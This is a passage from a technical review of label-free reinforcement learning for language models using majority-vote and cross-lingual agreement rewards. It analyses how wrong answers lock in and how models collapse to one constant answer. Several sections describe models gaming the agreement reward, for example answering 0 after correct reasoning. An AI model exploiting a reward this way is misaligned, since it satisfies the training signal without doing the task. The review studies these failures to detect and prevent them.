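| Qwen2.5, GRPO with gold labels | 7.7 | 1.7 |

DCO raised the share of facts answered consistently and correctly by 4.7 points on OLMo-2 and 6.5 on Qwen2.5. It also raised the share answered consistently but wrongly, by 2.6 and 1.3 points respectively. Wrong answers therefore made up 36 percent of the net gain in consistency for OLMo-2 and 17 percent for Qwen2.5. OLMo-2, the weaker model, gained more agreement on errors, as expected from the calculation with English accuracy. Its accuracy on PolyFact rose by only 0.9 points in the nine languages with more training text and 2.0 in the other three, which means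 that much of the new agreement came without new correct answers.

The paper defines total consistency as the share of facts answered correctly in all languages, but it doesn't define "consistently wrong" beyond the table's caption. The term could mean the same wrong option in all 12 languages or any wrong option in each. The first reading fits the numbers better. Before training, Qwen2.5 got nearly half of all answers wrong, yet only 1.7 percent of the facts were consistently wrong and 5.3 percent were consistently correct. If any combination of wrong options counted, the two shares should have been closer. If any wrong option does count, the rise in consistently wrong facts would mean that more facts were answered incorrectly in every language, which is a different kind of harm.

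The GRPO runs in PolyFact reward correct answers, so they don't test a reward for agreement itself, even though von Rad and colleagues call the method consistency-driven. The model earns 1 point for each language in which its answer matches the gold label, and a bonus point if all 12 are correct. It earns nothing for a wrong option, even if it picks the same one in every language, and loses half a point for an answer that isn't among the options. The share of consistent errors on PolyFact hardly changed.

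The result was less clear-cut on Global-MMLU-Lite, a harder test of general knowledge. After the same gold-label GRPO, OLMo-2's consistently correct answers rose by 0.2 percentage points and its consistently wrong ones by 1.5. The test has only about 400 questions per language, so the second increase amounts to about six questions and may be due to chance. Still, greater consistency can spread beyond the training questions without the accuracy gains that came with it there. Von Rad and colleagues warn that better recall across languages can also make false or biased associations more consistent.

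Separate counts of this kind are more useful than a single consistency score. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) sorts pairs of answers into both correct, one correct and both wrong, so that a gain in accuracy isn't mistaken for a gain in consistency. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) counts only how many of a model's correct English judgments stay correct in another language, because a symmetric score would reward a model that is wrong in both. Shared errors can't raise that measure, but it doesn't show how many there are. Both approaches need gold labels.

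### Questions whose answers should differ

Some questions have different correct answers in different countries. The number to dial for an ambulance is 119 in Japan and 911 in the United States. With English as the pivot, the reward would favor answering 911 in Japanese, and the correct answer for Japan, 119, would count as a mismatch.

Language is only a rough guide to country, since the emergency number for an English speaker is 999 in Britain but 911 in the United States. A question that names the country has the same correct answer in every language, so rewarding agreement makes sense again. Someone preparing training questions could name the country wherever the answer depends on it, or leave those questions out. The training program can't easily do this by itself, because legitimate differences and errors both appear as mismatches.

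In CALM, which votes across languages, Wang and colleagues seek agreement only on knowledge that doesn't depend on culture. The boundary isn't always clear, even in medicine. The heart works the same way everywhere, but vaccination schedules and doctors' legal duties vary from place to place. Liu and colleagues warn that enforcing consistency too strongly could erase legitimate differences between languages and cultures. The tests of DCO described earlier showed little harm of this kind, but DCO's training questions didn't depend on culture.

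Answers can also differ because words in different languages don't match exactly in meaning. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (2025) examines cases in which a chatbot gives conflicting answers to the same question in different languages. One view is that the model contradicts itself and should correct one of the answers. The other is that each answer may follow the norms of its own language, so there may be nothing to correct. For example, the Swahili word *ndugu* can mean a brother or a more distant relative. A model can correctly say yes when asked in Swahili whether a man's cousin is his *ndugu*, and no when asked in English whether the cousin is his brother. Translating *ndugu* as "brother" makes these correct answers appear to disagree, and an agreement reward would push the model to get one of them wrong.

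## How a wrong answer becomes fixed on one question

Most evidence on how a wrong answer becomes fixed comes from training with a majority-vote reward in a single language. The process is easiest to follow on one question.

### The first votes from a 55/45 split

Suppose the policy answers the robe problem with 4, which is wrong, 55 percent of the time and with 3, which is right, 45 percent of the time. Each vote uses nine rollouts. The table uses the one-parameter policy from the first section, with step size 1. It assumes that 4 wins every vote and that each answer's share of the rollouts equals the policy's probability of giving that answer.

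| Updates so far | Probability of the wrong answer | Chance that it wins the next vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 62% |
| 1 | 61% | 75% |
| 2 | 67% | 85% |
| 3 | 71% | 92% |
| 4 | 75% | 95% |
| 5 | 79% | 97% |

Each reward makes the wrong answer more probable, and the higher probability makes the next reward more likely.

The right answer still has a 38 percent chance of winning the first vote. If it wins by five rollouts to four, the update lowers the wrong answer's probability from 55 to 49 percent, and the right answer takes the lead. After five updates, the right answer has only about a 3 percent chance of winning a vote, and the same five-to-four win would lower the wrong answer's probability only from 79 to 74 percent. The right answer would then need several wins in a row to take the lead.

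### Two theorems about the leading answer

In their sharpening theorem for the majority-vote reward, He and colleagues prove that the policy's probability of giving the initial majority answer converges to 1. Different solutions that reach this answer keep their original proportions relative to one another, so the policy can still vary its reasoning while always reaching the same conclusion.

The theorem assumes that the same answer, correct or not, wins every vote, which He and colleagues expect when the number of rollouts is large enough. It also assumes that every update makes this answer more probable.

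The first assumption is doubtful when two answers have similar probabilities. Even with 64 rollouts, an answer with a probability of 45 percent beats one with a probability of 55 percent in about 21 percent of votes.

The theorem also gives a rate of convergence. If each step reaches the optimum, the probability left on other answers is multiplied by e^(−1/β) per step, where β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. At PASMR's coefficient of 0.01, one such step would put almost all the probability on a single answer. Real updates stop short of the optimum, so the rate is better read as an upper limit on the speed of convergence. The second assumption alone would even allow the favored answer's probability to level off below 1.

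The CoVo paper, *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, proves a similar proposition more briefly. Only the winning answer earns a reward, so each update raises the logarithm of its probability. That logarithm can't exceed zero, so it converges. If each answer has its own adjustable score, the updates shrink to zero only as the probability approaches 1. The proof assumes these separate scores, a small learning rate and a negligible KL penalty. It also assumes that the sampled vote always picks the policy's most probable answer, which again ignores the possibility that a less probable answer wins by chance and becomes the most probable.

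An experiment by He and colleagues suggests that training on a single problem only occasionally changes whether the model's answer to it is right. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems from MATH-500, for 100 epochs each. The reward was the average log-probability of a response's tokens, a measure of the model's confidence, so the experiment did not test voting directly. On 22 problems, training did not change whether the model's most likely response was correct. Two problems went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the two that improved, the response with the highest reward was usually correct during training, even though the model's most likely response was wrong at first.

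### How chance decides a close race

The theorems describe what happens once one answer keeps winning. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate which answer that will be. They say that a question has locked into an answer when its probability reaches 95 percent. Let g be the initial gap between the log-odds of the two leading answers. If every answer has its own adjustable score, the probability that the runner-up wins is approximately

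P(runner-up wins) = P( Y > g / (σ√η) ),

where Y is a standard normal random variable, η is the effective step size, and σ measures the accumulated randomness of the votes. This lock-in law becomes exact as the steps become small. In that limit, answers that start clearly behind the two leaders never win.

For two answers and nine rollouts, σ is about 0.46. A 55/45 split gives a gap of 0.20. The updates in the table above correspond to η = 0.5. At that step size, the right answer's chance of eventually winning is about 27 percent according to the formula, but the step is too large for the formula to be accurate. At η = 0.1, the chance is 8 percent, or 39 percent if the split starts at 51/49.

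With more rollouts, the model is less likely to become fixed on the answer that starts out less probable. If two answers start at 55 and 45 percent and η = 0.1, raising the number of rollouts from nine to 64 lowers that chance from 8 to about 1 percent. As with a single vote, more rollouts help only if the answer that starts out more probable is correct.

In a real network, the scores of different answers depend on shared parameters, so an update that lowers one score also changes the others. Suppose B and D are the leading options on a multiple-choice question and A is far behind. Training lowers A's score because A keeps losing the vote. If the parameters tie A closely to B, the same updates also lower B's score, and D can win even though B started slightly ahead.

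Hwang and colleagues call this effect spillover. They measure it before training by calculating how strongly a change in each answer's score moves the others. Spillover adds a shift b to the gap, so the formula becomes

P(runner-up wins) = P( Y > (g + b) / (σ′√η) ),

where σ′ also includes the randomness that the other answers contribute. A negative b helps the runner-up. The typical shift was 0.22 times the random variation for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 0.73 times for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and 1.12 times for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For the smallest model, the ties between answers typically mattered more than luck.

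The researchers tested the theory on those three models with 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test with ten options per question. Each model answered with a single letter and wrote no reasoning, so they could read the exact probability of every answer. They trained the models with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. In most runs, they trained the model on one question until the probability of one letter reached 95 percent.

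Before training, Hwang and colleagues simulated each run from the starting probabilities and the measured spillover. They compared these forecasts with those of a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes using the gap, the top probability and the entropy. Although the simulation used no outcome data, its predicted probabilities had a lower mean squared error in every setting, by 0.057 to 0.084. The formula without spillover did badly and needed step sizes 12 to 40 times larger than the real ones to match the outcomes.

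The model was also trained on sets of 2 to 64 questions together. In the sets of 64, the answer that led at the start won on 68 percent of the questions, compared with 83 percent when the model was trained on the same questions separately. Updates on other questions can therefore also determine which answer wins when the lead is small.

In the sets where training continued for 300 steps, 1,792 questions locked into an answer, and no other answer later overtook it. If the questions were independent, this would put the true rate of reversal below about 0.2 percent. The questions were trained on shared parameters, so the uncertainty is larger, but the result is still strong evidence that lock-in rarely reverses in this setup, which had no KL penalty and no reward for exploration. Hwang and colleagues leave open whether long written solutions behave the same way.

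### The correct-answer extinction window

Long solutions do show a similar pattern. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual mathematics problems during majority-vote training, using three models and four sets of problems, in one language and without a KL penalty. The extinction window is the early period in which the correct answer still gets some votes, before training nearly eliminates it.

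The main warning sign is the flip rate, which measures how often the majority answer to a problem changes from one step to the next and can be computed without gold labels. It typically rises while answers compete and falls when one of them takes over. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, the share of correct rollouts fell from 41.1 percent while the flip rate was high to 3.3 percent after it collapsed.

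A low flip rate alone doesn't show that the winning answer is wrong, because the rate also falls when the correct answer takes over and is low from the start on problems the model always gets right. Lin and colleagues therefore also record whether the model's answers to a problem ever disagreed. This helps to find problems where a wrong answer could become fixed, but it can't show which answer was right.

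They describe a wrong answer as locked in once it has more than half the rollouts. The lock-in law suggests that this threshold is too low. In the two-answer example, a wrong answer with 55 percent of the rollouts still has a real chance of losing, especially when the steps are large. The 95 percent threshold of Hwang and colleagues is safer, but by that point few, if any, rollouts are still correct.

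Across the three models, 21.6 percent of problems were "degraded", meaning that the model at first answered them correctly at least half the time, but its accuracy later fell by more than 20 percentage points. Only 0.7 percent were "learned", meaning that accuracy rose from under 15 percent to at least 50 percent. The share of degraded problems varied widely by model. On MATH-500, it was 53.8 percent for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 13.8 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 0.8 percent for Qwen3-4B.

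The Llama figure is hard to reconcile with the other results. Lin and colleagues report that overall accuracy rose from 43.9 to 52.1 percent on the same problems, which they say hid the damage. But accuracy on the degraded problems fell by an average of 63 points. Even if the model had solved all of those problems every time at the start, the changes they list would leave a final average of no more than about 31 percent. The 52.1 percent may come from an earlier checkpoint than the problem counts. The results for the Qwen models are easier to reconcile, so they are a better guide to how much damage the vote does.

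### The loop between two languages

The experiments above cover one language, so applying their results to two is an inference. That inference depends mainly on whether training can change the answers that serve as the standard.

Suppose we train on both English and Swahili and reward answers that match the pooled majority. The policy gives the wrong answer to the robe problem in 70 percent of its English rollouts and 40 percent of its Swahili ones. Most Swahili rollouts are correct at first, but 55 percent of the pooled rollouts are wrong. The same simple policy, with a separate parameter for each language, then changes as follows.

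| Updates so far | Wrong in English | Wrong in Swahili | Chance that an English and a Swahili rollout agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 40% | 46% |
| 2 | 78% | 52% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 69% | 63% |

After two updates, the majority answer in Swahili is also wrong. The Swahili answers now appear to confirm the English error, but they changed only because training rewarded them for matching the pool. This change raises the agreement rate.

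The second language can also correct the first. If 55 percent of the English rollouts and 30 percent of the Swahili ones are wrong, most of the pooled answers are right, and the reward moves both languages toward the right answer. A second language affects which answer is most common at the start of training, and by how much. It helps most before training has fixed one answer.

English answers can change even if only Swahili rollouts earn rewards. The two languages share parameters, so making 4 more likely in Swahili can also make it more likely in English. If the program then takes a new English answer from the current policy, as PASMR does, the pseudo-label is more likely to be 4. The results from jointly trained questions make this plausible, since an update on one prompt changed the outcome on another. But this effect doesn't have to dominate, since the English error rate fell in PASMR's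 runs.

Co-Reward is similar to the two-language vote but works in a single language, asking the model the original question and a paraphrase. According to He and colleagues, a rollout earns one reward for matching the majority answer to the original and another for matching the majority answer to the paraphrase. They argue that all rewards based on a model's own outputs, including this one, make its already likely answers more likely. Votes in two languages probably differ more at the start than votes on two paraphrases, but training would still make them more alike.

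A frozen target, such as a stored vote or the one in PCO, breaks this loop but keeps the initial error. If the program stores one English vote over 64 rollouts, an answer with a 55 percent probability wins about 79 percent of the time, and training then pushes the Swahili answers toward it throughout. The target is therefore chosen by a single vote before training rather than by competition between the answers during training.

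### Slowing, checking and weighting the vote

Lin and colleagues designed TTRL-Guard to intervene while the correct answer still receives some votes. It reduces the weight of updates on questions whose majority answer keeps changing, which slows convergence before the majority has settled. It also gives a small reward to minority answers that appear in at least a quarter of the rollouts. Once one answer dominates a question that was previously in dispute, it skips 70 percent of the updates on that question, up to a limit.

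The first part has to scale the whole update, because GRPO's normalization would cancel any scaling applied only to a question's rewards. The second part can reward a wrong minority answer as easily as a right one, and Lin and colleagues found that giving minority answers too much weight lowered accuracy.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy fell markedly on 15.8 percent of MATH-500 problems without TTRL-Guard and on 5.4 percent with it. These shares include problems that started with lower accuracy. For Llama, the share fell from 60.2 to 28.0 percent, although the doubts about the first Llama figure apply here too. The next table gives average accuracy, in percent, over the four sets of problems. It includes SCOPE, which weights the vote by the model's confidence at each step of its reasoning.

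| Model | Before training | Plain majority vote | SCOPE | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.3 | 24.1 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.3 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3 | 57.6 | 59.5 | 59.7 |

About two thirds of TTRL-Guard's advantage over the plain vote for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct comes from AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 15.6 to 24.1 percent. That set has only 30 questions, so the gain is two or three questions. The method works best when the model's starting accuracy is roughly 30 to 70 percent. It also needs different settings for different datasets, and there is no obvious way to choose those settings without gold labels.

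Confidence weighting helped Llama a great deal but did not help Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. CoVo also uses confidence, but it checks at each step of a solution which candidate answer the model gives the highest probability. On MMLU, the solution's own final answer had the highest probability at 82 percent of the steps in correct responses and 24 percent in incorrect ones.

Despite this large difference, CoVo was only 0.2 to 0.4 points more accurate than the majority-vote reward on MATH-500, across three models. The averages for incorrect responses combine rare mistakes with common ones. The common mistakes are the ones that win majority votes, and they may look as steady as correct solutions.

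A tool can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the model's confidence. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called T3RL, in which a language model turns each solution into a short Python program. T3RL runs the program and compares its output with the solution's answer. A solution that passes this check counts as several votes, while a solution that fails still counts as one vote.

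Suppose 55 of 100 rollouts give the wrong answer and 45 give the right one. If the check passes 80 percent of the correct solutions and 20 percent of the wrong ones, the right answer wins when each verified solution counts for more than 1.4 votes. With a weight of 2, it wins by 81 votes to 66.

T3RL improved modestly on the plain vote, raising the average over three mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 to 2.9 points for each of five models. The largest gain on a single benchmark was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B went from 15.8 to 20.8 percent. With the tool, that model's accuracy rose from 95.0 to 95.2 percent on the easiest MATH-500 problems and from 47.0 to 49.0 percent on the hardest.

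These results can't be compared directly with those for TTRL-Guard. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, Liao and colleagues report 61.6 percent with the plain majority vote, while Lin and colleagues report only 57.3 percent with their safeguards.

In two-language training, the tool can catch an error in calculation but may miss a misreading of the question. If the Swahili translation of the robe problem loses the word "half", a program that adds 2 and 2 runs correctly and confirms the answer 4. The check would be more useful if the program were written from the original English question, though an error in the original would still go undetected.

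Hwang and colleagues suggest using their forecasts to decide where to use a few gold labels. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up was right on 113 of the 500 questions they selected. Supplying a label for such a question before the first votes could tip a close vote toward the right answer, but it would change almost nothing on a question where the right answer already had a large lead.

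## Collapse to one answer for every question

Training on agreement can also produce a model that gives the same answer, such as 0, to every question. A model that has only settled on a wrong answer to the robe problem can still give different answers to other questions. The recorded cases of collapse to one answer come from training in a single language, but training in two languages would reward it too.

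### Why a constant answer earns full marks

Suppose a policy answers 0 to every question. All its rollouts agree, so each one earns a majority-vote reward of 1. Its English and Swahili answers also agree, which gives it a perfect match score. Under the logarithmic reward of Elhady and colleagues, an answer that makes up the whole pool earns log 1, or zero, the highest possible value. On multiple-choice questions, the policy could always pick A. A PASMR policy could even write the same easy English question every time.

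A policy that solved every problem would get the same reward as one that gave the same answer to every question. Switching to a constant answer raises the reward most on hard questions, where rollouts disagree. If 30 percent of rollouts give the most common answer, the switch raises the average reward from 0.3 to 1. On an easy question with 95 percent agreement, it adds only 0.05.

The policy is also unlikely to recover. A rare correct answer loses the vote, so training makes it even less probable. Once every rollout answers 0, the reward no longer changes the policy.

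Pseudo-labels from a frozen model remove the incentive to give every question the same answer. If the stored majority vote is 0 on 3 percent of the questions, a policy that always answers 0 earns an average reward of 0.03. The same reasoning applies to PCO's frozen target. Methods that derive their target from the current policy lack this protection.

### Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DAPO problems

Shafayat and colleagues demonstrated this kind of collapse in May 2025. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority votes, using 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 from past AIME competitions, and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder set. When the model trained on DAPO, its accuracy on separate test problems at first rose about as fast as it did with gold labels. Accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while the gold-label run kept improving. By step 1,200, the model answered every problem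 with 1, surrounded by unrelated words.

Each step used 16 problems, so one pass through DAPO takes about 1,087 steps. At its peak, the model had therefore seen roughly 37 to 55 percent of the problems, normally once each. Repeated votes on the same question can't explain a decline that begins this early. Training must have taught the model a habit that carried over to new questions, such as giving the same answer every time.

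Training on the easier MATH problems delayed the decline, but accuracy still fell after two passes. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO but stayed stable on MATH.

### An alarm that needs no gold labels

As accuracy on the test problems fell, the majority-vote reward and the average KL divergence per token both jumped. Shafayat and colleagues used a KL penalty throughout, but its coefficient was only 0.001.

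A penalty this small could fail to prevent collapse. Suppose a collapsed response has 20 tokens with an average log-ratio of 10. The log-ratios add up to 200, so with a coefficient of 0.001 the penalty is 0.2. If switching to a constant answer raises the average reward from 0.4 to 1, the gain of 0.6 is still larger than the penalty.

The divergence can reveal the collapse even though the penalty is too weak to stop it. The penalty has to outweigh the gain in reward to prevent the collapse, but a person watching the divergence only has to notice the jump. But the jump gave little advance warning because it came just as accuracy began to fall. It is mainly useful for deciding when to stop training and return to an earlier checkpoint.

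### Correct reasoning followed by 0

Some collapsed models still solve the problem before they give the constant answer. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. Accuracy improved, then collapsed after about 500 steps. They print two responses from step 846, which must come from a longer run than the 496 updates listed in their settings.

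One question is how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration, and the model correctly calculates 68.4 grams. The other is the top speed of a wheel that a motor drives against friction, and the model derives the right formula. In both cases, the model then gives 0 as its final answer and receives the full reward. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar case in which a model correctly adds 109 and 33 to get 142, then answers 0.

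The correct reasoning had no effect on the majority-vote reward. The 0 plausibly began as a default answer that the model gave when it was unsure. A default answer can win the vote on many unrelated hard questions, while each correct answer usually wins only on its own question.

This form of collapse could be hard to see in the KL divergence. Suppose the reference model, after the correct reasoning, would answer 0 only once in a million times. Always answering 0 then adds 13.8 nats to the divergence, or about 0.05 per token in a 300-token response. Counting final answers across unrelated questions would show the collapse much more clearly, and it doesn't need gold labels either.

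Response length can also be a sign of collapse. In some of Zhang and colleagues' runs, responses became short under the majority-vote reward and longer under the gold-label reward. But length alone isn't a reliable test, since the response in the sucrose example still contained its reasoning.

### What changes the timing

In March 2026, He and colleagues tested whether better training settings could prevent the decline. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems with a majority-vote reward. Accuracy at first matched or exceeded that of gold-label training, then fell as the model's own reward kept rising. Besides the KL penalty, which delayed collapse only slightly, they varied three settings, one at a time:

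| Setting | Less stable | More stable |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts per question | 32: collapse within 180 steps; 16: within 220 | 8 or fewer: stable for one pass |
| Questions per update | 1: collapse within 20 steps | 64: most stable |
| Sampling temperature | 0.6 or 0.8: pseudo-label accuracy soon becomes unstable | 1.2: stable for longer, but with a lower peak |

When they combined the most stable choices, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. They conclude that the settings affect when collapse happens but not whether it does. The evidence supports this well for this model and these problems, though no finite set of runs can rule out a setting that prevents collapse.

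The effect of rollouts is surprising, because chance is less likely to decide a larger vote. He et al. suggest that more rollouts also strengthen the signal favoring the majority answer, which speeds up convergence. A more reliable vote doesn't help if the policy is moving toward giving the same answer to every question.

Update size matters partly because it changes the number of updates. Each step used 64 questions, so updating after every question makes 64 updates per step, or 1,280 in twenty steps. That is slightly more than the 1,000 or so in the most stable run, which made one update per step. He and colleagues blame outdated rollouts, since the later updates in a step use responses from an earlier version of the policy. That may contribute, but the larger number of updates could explain most of the difference.

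Whether and when training collapses also depends on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, while a version fine-tuned on instructions improved first and collapsed later. Among 1.5-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed by step 200, but a related model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning stayed stable throughout. Larger models were not more stable. Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed well before the 1.7-billion-parameter version, and an 8-billion-parameter OctoThinker model collapsed about 40 steps before the 3-billion-parameter one.

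Rahman and colleagues tested the role of earlier training more directly. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems with written-out reasoning. The resulting model improved substantially under a majority-vote reward. A version fine-tuned on the same problems with only the final solutions did not. The written reasoning therefore enabled the improvement, though the extra mathematical text increased its effect.

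These results suggest that a language in which the model reasons badly may be especially vulnerable to collapse. This is an inference, because the experiments compared models and subjects rather than languages. The risk matters because people most want to use agreement training for the languages in which a model is weak.

He and colleagues also use the timing of the collapse to predict how much a model will gain from gold-label training. Their "model collapse step" is the first step at which reward accuracy falls below 1 percent. Reward accuracy is the share of rollouts whose majority-vote reward matches the one a gold label would give. A wrong answer that loses the vote correctly earns 0, so reward accuracy falls this low only when nearly all rollouts agree on wrong answers.

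With settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models reached this point between steps 14 and 195. The models that lasted longer generally gained more from gold-label training, though seven models is a small sample. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training. He et al. describe the test as needing no gold labels, but their definition of reward accuracy compares each reward with the gold-label one. Without gold labels, a user could see that the rollouts had become unanimous but not whether they were wrong.

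### Early stopping, easy problems and small training sets

Stopping training early can limit the accuracy lost to collapse, and a few gold labels are enough to choose when to stop. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1 percent of DAPO, about 174 problems, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so the checkpoint they kept was close to the best one for every test set.

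In two-language training, the same gold labels could be used for both languages if someone translated the 174 problems. Separate accuracy scores would then show whether accuracy began to fall first in the weaker language. Early stopping preserves the best checkpoint but doesn't make further training useful.

Shafayat and colleagues also trained on only the easiest third of DAPO. They chose these problems either by the original model's accuracy, which requires gold labels, or by the share of its answers that matched the majority answer, which does not. Neither version collapsed in three passes, which take about as many steps as one pass through the full set. Both reached accuracy comparable to gold-label training on all the problems.

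The average reward on the easy problems quickly approached 1 and settled around 0.9, so giving the same answer to every question could raise it only slightly. Avoiding collapse by training on easy problems means leaving out the harder ones. Shafayat and colleagues also warn that longer training could still cause collapse.

He and colleagues trained for 600 steps on random samples of DAPO, using 32 problems per step. Training remained stable on samples of 32 and 128 problems but collapsed on samples of 512 or more. They repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds. Repetition alone doesn't cause this collapse, since the smallest run stayed stable while repeating each problem 600 times, and the largest, with 16,384 problems, collapsed despite using each one only slightly more than once.

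With 32 problems, the model can learn a separate answer to each one. Once its rollouts agree, the reward stops changing the policy. In a large set, the model keeps seeing new problems, so it gains more reward from a behavior that produces agreement on any question. Shafayat and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the stability they saw when training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

Training on a small set of problems preserves the model's general ability, but the model can still settle on wrong answers to those problems. He et al. trained a model on 32 problems for which its original majority vote was wrong. After 100 steps, its majority answers to these problems were consistently wrong, yet its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved.

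The KL divergence was a less obvious sign of collapse in these runs than in the DAPO run by Shafayat and colleagues. It reached 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. A threshold that separates those two cases might not work for another model or dataset, so a sudden change within one run is probably a more useful warning than any fixed threshold.

### Paraphrases and a slowly changing teacher

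A paraphrase is the closest tested substitute for a second language. Zhang and colleagues had a larger outside model, Qwen3-32B, rewrite each problem with different words and a different setting but the same answer. The majority answer to each version then serves as the pseudo-label for the other.

Their second method keeps the original wording and takes the pseudo-labels from a teacher, a separate copy of the model that changes slowly. After each step, the teacher's parameters become a weighted average of their old values and the policy's. The policy's share of the average starts at about 1 percent and shrinks toward 0.01 percent. A third method combines the teacher with the paraphrases.

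The table shows percent accuracy on MATH-500. The first three rows are for training on 7,500 MATH problems, and the last three are for training on about 14,000 English DAPO problems.

| Model and training set | Before | Majority vote | Paraphrases | Slow teacher | Both | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH | 72.4 | 79.8 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 81.4 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH | 71.2 | 77.4 | 78.8 | 78.0 | 78.6 | 78.6 |
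| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH | 39.2 | 46.8 | 50.2 | 49.8 | 51.6 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 72.4 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 80.6 | 81.6 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, DAPO | 71.2 | 73.4 | 73.8 | 77.8 | 79.2 | 83.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, DAPO | 39.2 | 42.8 | 46.0 | 49.8 | 48.6 | 49.4 |

Paraphrases kept training stable on MATH but didn't prevent collapse on DAPO. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the MATH problems may allow more varied rewording. The difference also fits the pattern that harder problems lead to earlier collapse. In either case, paraphrasing doesn't rule out a constant answer, because a model that answers 0 to every question still gives matching answers to both wordings.

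The majority-vote scores understate the damage from collapse. A model that answered 0 to everything would do very badly on MATH-500, so these scores probably come from checkpoints before the worst of the decline. The training curves are better evidence about stability than the table.

When Qwen3-8B-Base trained on both wordings, it scored 81.2 percent if the wordings exchanged pseudo-labels and 80.2 percent if each wording used its own majority vote. Llama scored 50.2 percent with the exchange and 48.0 percent without it. Both models scored higher with the exchange, but each difference could be chance on a test of 500 problems.

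The slow teacher stayed stable on both training sets and outscored the plain majority vote by 2.0 to 7.0 points on DAPO. Freezing the teacher lowered the MATH-500 score from 80.6 to 78.0 percent for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 49.8 to 45.0 percent for Llama, probably because a frozen teacher's pseudo-labels can't improve as the policy learns.

These runs lasted about 300 steps on DAPO, and the teacher was barely changing by the end. Under the published schedule, the policy's parameters from the last 100 steps would make up only about 8 percent of the final teacher. A policy that collapsed late in training would therefore have had little time to corrupt its pseudo-labels. The results show that a slowly updated teacher can delay the feedback between the policy and its labels, but not that it can prevent collapse in a much longer run.

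### What is known about two languages

A second language may make collapse harder to reach. If the policy's default answer is 1 in English and 0 in Swahili, giving those answers earns little agreement reward until training makes them the same. Translating a question also changes a model's reasoning more than paraphrasing it does, so translation may delay collapse for longer. Once both languages share a default answer, however, the agreement reward no longer discourages the policy from giving it to every question.

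Elhady and colleagues trained a model in many languages and saw steady gains over 160 steps, using a low sampling temperature chosen for stability. Training in only one language, He and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with temperatures of 0.6 and 0.8 less stable than 1.0. The experiments used different models, rewards and problems, so a temperature that works in one setting may not be safe in another.

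The multilingual run stopped at 160 steps, before most of the collapses described above, including those at 180 and 220 steps with many rollouts. Its questions also came from GSM8K, which is much easier than DAPO. However, the full run processed 51,200 prompts across its ten languages, although these were versions of only 1,000 questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had processed fewer than 10,000 prompts when its accuracy peaked on DAPO.

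These results don't show whether a second language prevents collapse or only delays it. A direct test would train the same model on the same hard problems for well over 1,000 steps, once in English alone and once in both English and Swahili. Both runs would need equal numbers of rollouts and updates, since either can change when collapse occurs. The researchers could then compare accuracy in each language and count how often the model gives the same final answer to unrelated questions.

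## Why many wrong rewards cancel out and others add up

Training on majority votes often works nearly as well as training on gold labels, even when many of the votes are wrong. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on its own majority votes for 20 steps, then examined its rollouts on the next 256 problems. On 165 of these problems, some rollouts were right and others wrong, and the majority answer was wrong on 81 of them. Yet the update from the majority-vote reward pointed within 14 degrees of the update from gold labels.

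Part of the explanation is that a wrong pseudo-label still produces many correct rewards. Suppose five of 16 rollouts for the robe problem give the wrong answer, 4, three give the right answer, 3, and the other eight give various other wrong answers. The vote wrongly rewards the first five and wrongly gives nothing to the next three, but it correctly gives nothing to the other eight. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of research on faulty rewards, cites a majority-vote run by Zuo and colleagues in which, at the start, only 37 percent of the pseudo-labels but 92 percent of the rewards were correct.

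Wilson and colleagues argue that wrong rewards usually don't all reinforce the same mistake, because the errors on different questions have little in common. If they did, even a small share of wrong rewards could harm the model.

### One update for many questions

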